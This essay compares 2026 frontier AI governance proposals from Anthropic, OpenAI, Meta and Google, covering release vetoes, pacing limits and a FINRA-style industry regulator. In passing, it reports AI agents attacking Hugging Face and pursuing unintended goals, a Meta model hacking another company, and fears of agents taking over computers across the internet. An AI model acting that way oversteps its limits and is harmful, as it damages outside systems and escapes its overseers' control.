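Two days after the Axios article, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Anthropic could object without contradicting itself, because it had asked for a blocking power with safeguards against misuse. But critics could fairly reply that a government might use a new blocking power just as abruptly.

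### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more than a power to block individual models. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

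The plan has three steps, which countries and companies could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government help because of antitrust law.
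3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. Amodei believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent them on safety research. A company that spent the time on new products instead would face the same dangers later, no better prepared.

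In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf's worry is roughly that coordination would protect that advantage.

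Whether a slowdown would protect the leading company depends on how the limit works. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and a rival's scores 80. If neither company may improve by more than 10 points a year, the rival cannot catch up as long as Anthropic uses its full allowance. If neither may go above 110 until safety research advances, the rival can close the gap. Amodei's limit on the rate of progress sounds more like the first rule, although he did not set a number.

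*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Anthropic had by then begun working with evaluators inside the company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and thinks a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Obeying stricter state laws and paying damages would cost Anthropic money, so these two requests are hard to explain as commercial strategy.

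Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes rivals will follow its example on safety practices, though Amodei concedes that by staying ahead, the company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, getting rivals to copy them would do little to make up for a faster race.

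### OpenAI's route through the states

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in early June, as Trump signed his order on testing. The plan has three parts: a national framework based on state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider programme to help society withstand AI's dangers. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to evaluate the risks, whereas Trump had chosen the National Security Agency.

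OpenAI's later newsletter *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* suggested that CAISI could set standards, certify evaluators and track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under this plan, CAISI could not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's plan, identifies this as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's plan, under which the government could stop or reverse a release.

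Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could still launch a model in which CAISI had found a serious danger. Officials would probably pressure the company, as they did when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. If Congress wrote it well, a formal power to block launches would at least come with published criteria and a right of appeal.

OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first and Congress then builds a national law from those that several large states share. OpenAI argues that this would make it easier to agree on a single national system, and that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access for testing the most advanced models. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, states would keep the lead on subjects such as child safety, energy and education.

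This position is more favorable to state laws than OpenAI's was in 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047, but it still leads to national rules for frontier models. The state laws would shape those rules, and Congress could easily copy their weaknesses too. For example, California defines a safety incident so narrowly that it did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's approach would let a state fix such a gap after Congress had acted, while OpenAI's might not.

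### Meta's early access without a veto

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that the greatest danger is a single person, company, government or AI with far more power than everyone else. If many people have capable AI agents, he expects them to keep each other in check. He published the essay on 10 August 2026, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

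Zuckerberg therefore opposes a fixed review before release and proposes that developers instead give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and technical staff. Officials could use the unfinished model to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems while the developer continued training. The Cato Institute (2026) describes this as more flexible than screening each model for up to a month.

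Earlier access would be an improvement, because a review shortly before release can easily come too late to prevent incidents during internal testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. But a checkpoint can't show everything about the finished product, since later training may add abilities and the developer may not yet have built the safeguards that officials need to test. If officials found a danger that they could not fix in time, Meta's plan would give them no way to delay the launch.

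Meta's own board would have more say. Its independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes that elect those directors, wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone, and he encouraged other companies to adopt the same arrangement.

Zuckerberg's main argument against a review period is that delaying American models "even by a month" could let foreign competitors get ahead. He concedes that taking more time may be safer when American companies have a longer lead. His argument is therefore against applying one timetable to every model, and it depends on how close competitors are, which officials and companies may judge differently. In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).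 He rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already had strong commercial and legal reasons to make models safe. The two positions are compatible because a delay by one company harms national competitiveness less than a delay by all of them.

Meta and Anthropic also disagree about how much evidence should come before a rule. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Anthropic would require tests and safeguards before such examples appear. Waiting makes sense for harms that start small, such as minor hacking, because people can learn from each incident, but it is much riskier for an engineered virus, since the first example could be a pandemic.

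Several of Meta's other requests suit a company that is behind its competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Meta has long supported open models but has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg asks for fewer restrictions on training data and defends distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation helps trailing companies more than the leading companies whose models they learn from.

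The essay does not mention outside audits, but seven weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which promises an external auditor or evaluator.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

Google wants a regulator that the industry pays for and the government supervises, modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) identifies the main features of such bodies as compulsory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto what they do.

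Suppose a broker puts a retired customer's savings into very risky shares. FINRA's staff can demand the firm's records and bring a case. If a hearing panel finds a violation, it can fine the broker or ban them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The firm can't avoid this by resigning from FINRA, because almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong.

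The SEC can also change FINRA's rules, and FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable. But it concludes that the model may suit AI because ordinary federal rule-making is too slow.

### How closely Google's plan follows FINRA

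In Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the company calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO.

| | FINRA | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokerage firms, by law | Developers of frontier models |
| Funding | Industry | Industry |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Undecided; Commerce, Treasury and Energy are examples |
| Board | Public majority | Independent and industry members, in unspecified proportions |
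| Checks on members | Its own examiners | Outside auditors and the company's own statement |
| Penalties and appeals | Fines, suspensions and bans, with appeals | Not described |
| Findings | Publishes disciplinary cases | Receives audit reports in confidence |

The two have similar funding and general structure, and differ most in enforcement. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would declare to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and used appropriate standards. An auditor would check once a year whether it had followed the framework, so a false declaration could go unnoticed for many months while people used the model. Google expects audits to test models against common standards once FARO has them.

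FINRA also regulates thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on investors. FARO might have fewer than ten members, so expelling one would remove a large part of the industry, which makes the threat less believable. With so few members, each company might also expect its own seat on the board. Thomas proposes that developers elect a limited number of industry members and that independent members hold a majority.

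Some of Google's other examples are weaker. Google lists the American Medical Association among bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but American doctors don't have to join it, and they get their licenses from state medical boards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation is a better comparison. It writes standards for the power grid, and a federal energy regulator can order it to propose a standard on a particular problem.

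Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. It would give the body a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a comparable proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC would supervise the body. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulating industry, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

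Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body that would start without a government supervisor. Having a government supervisor is what most clearly separates FINRA from a trade association.

### Where Google's expertise ends

Google's plan combines technical advice with political choices and requests that would help its business. Its technical advice includes a warning that the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger, since two models trained with the same number of calculations can have very different abilities. Google would start with 10²⁶ calculations as a rough test, then replace it with a measure of what a model can do. It also has good reason to start with audits of procedure, since experts don't yet agree on standards for judging the models themselves.

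Google wants FARO's board to weigh safety against "speed to market". Technical knowledge can't settle how to do that, who should sit on the board, or which dangers count. Google's test for a frontier model would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control, which Anthropic includes. A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that Google was helping to define "what counts as an AI problem" as well as recommending rules.

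Google's commercial interest is clearest in the protections it proposes for companies under audit. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, companies could respond and plan corrections before a report became final, and the public would never see the report. Some secrecy about security flaws is sensible, but complete confidentiality isn't necessary, since Anthropic proposes that evaluators publish their reviews. In the same paper, Google argues that "fair use" covers AI training on public data and asks Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own product.

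Google also hopes other countries will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. This could avoid duplicate testing. It would also mean that an organisation partly run by American developers had cleared those developers' models for use abroad.

### Research on the industry's influence

AI companies can shape policy well before a bill reaches a vote. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak rules, and about rules that favour some goals at the expense of others.

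These interviews can suggest where to look, but they record opinions and can't measure how much companies changed a policy. Documents can provide firmer evidence. In 2023, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament's later draft of the AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. This matched OpenAI's position, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the documents don't show whose lobbying influenced the draft.

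The history of the FINRA idea is ambiguous in the same way. Thomas proposed such a body in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, Hassabis promoted it in July, and the White House was reviewing its own version within days. This sequence is consistent with Google setting the agenda, but also with officials and companies separately finding an outside lawyer's idea attractive.

### Objections from smaller developers and campaigners

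Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, published a response about who gets to define the rules for AI. Pielemeier and colleagues cite the response as an example of competitors resisting the leading companies' calls for regulation.

Smaller developers have good reason to be wary, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If evaluations, security and legal work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $200 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. Google's plan has no such exemption for a company that develops a frontier model.

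Exempting a company from FARO membership would also deny it a vote. Thomas notes that because the membership rules would determine both who pays and who votes, the largest companies would want to set the boundary themselves. Thomas would have the government supervisor set the threshold instead, and would include start-ups that train very large models so that they have a say.

Campaigners have broader objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to organise a pause in advanced AI development. None of the five companies asks for a pause. Pielemeier and colleagues want rules grounded in human rights that clearly assign responsibility and liability. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, an objection that applies to every company's plan.

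### Whether governments could write the rules alone

The strongest reply to these critics is that rules written without developers may not work. For example, the export order against Anthropic in June was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, because Anthropic found it too impractical to block only foreigners (The Next Web, 2026). Anyone who ran the service could have warned officials about this problem.

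Thomas adds that experienced AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. An industry-funded body could hire them. It might also be harder for a president to control, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but not the board of a private organisation.

These are good reasons to consult developers and to use industry money to hire experts, but weaker reasons to let developers decide how strict the rules should be. Thomas expects an industry body left to itself would write one set of rules that met the legal minimum and then stop. The supervisor should therefore be able to demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's version is inadequate. For that threat to work, the government would still need enough experts of its own to recognise an inadequate rule.
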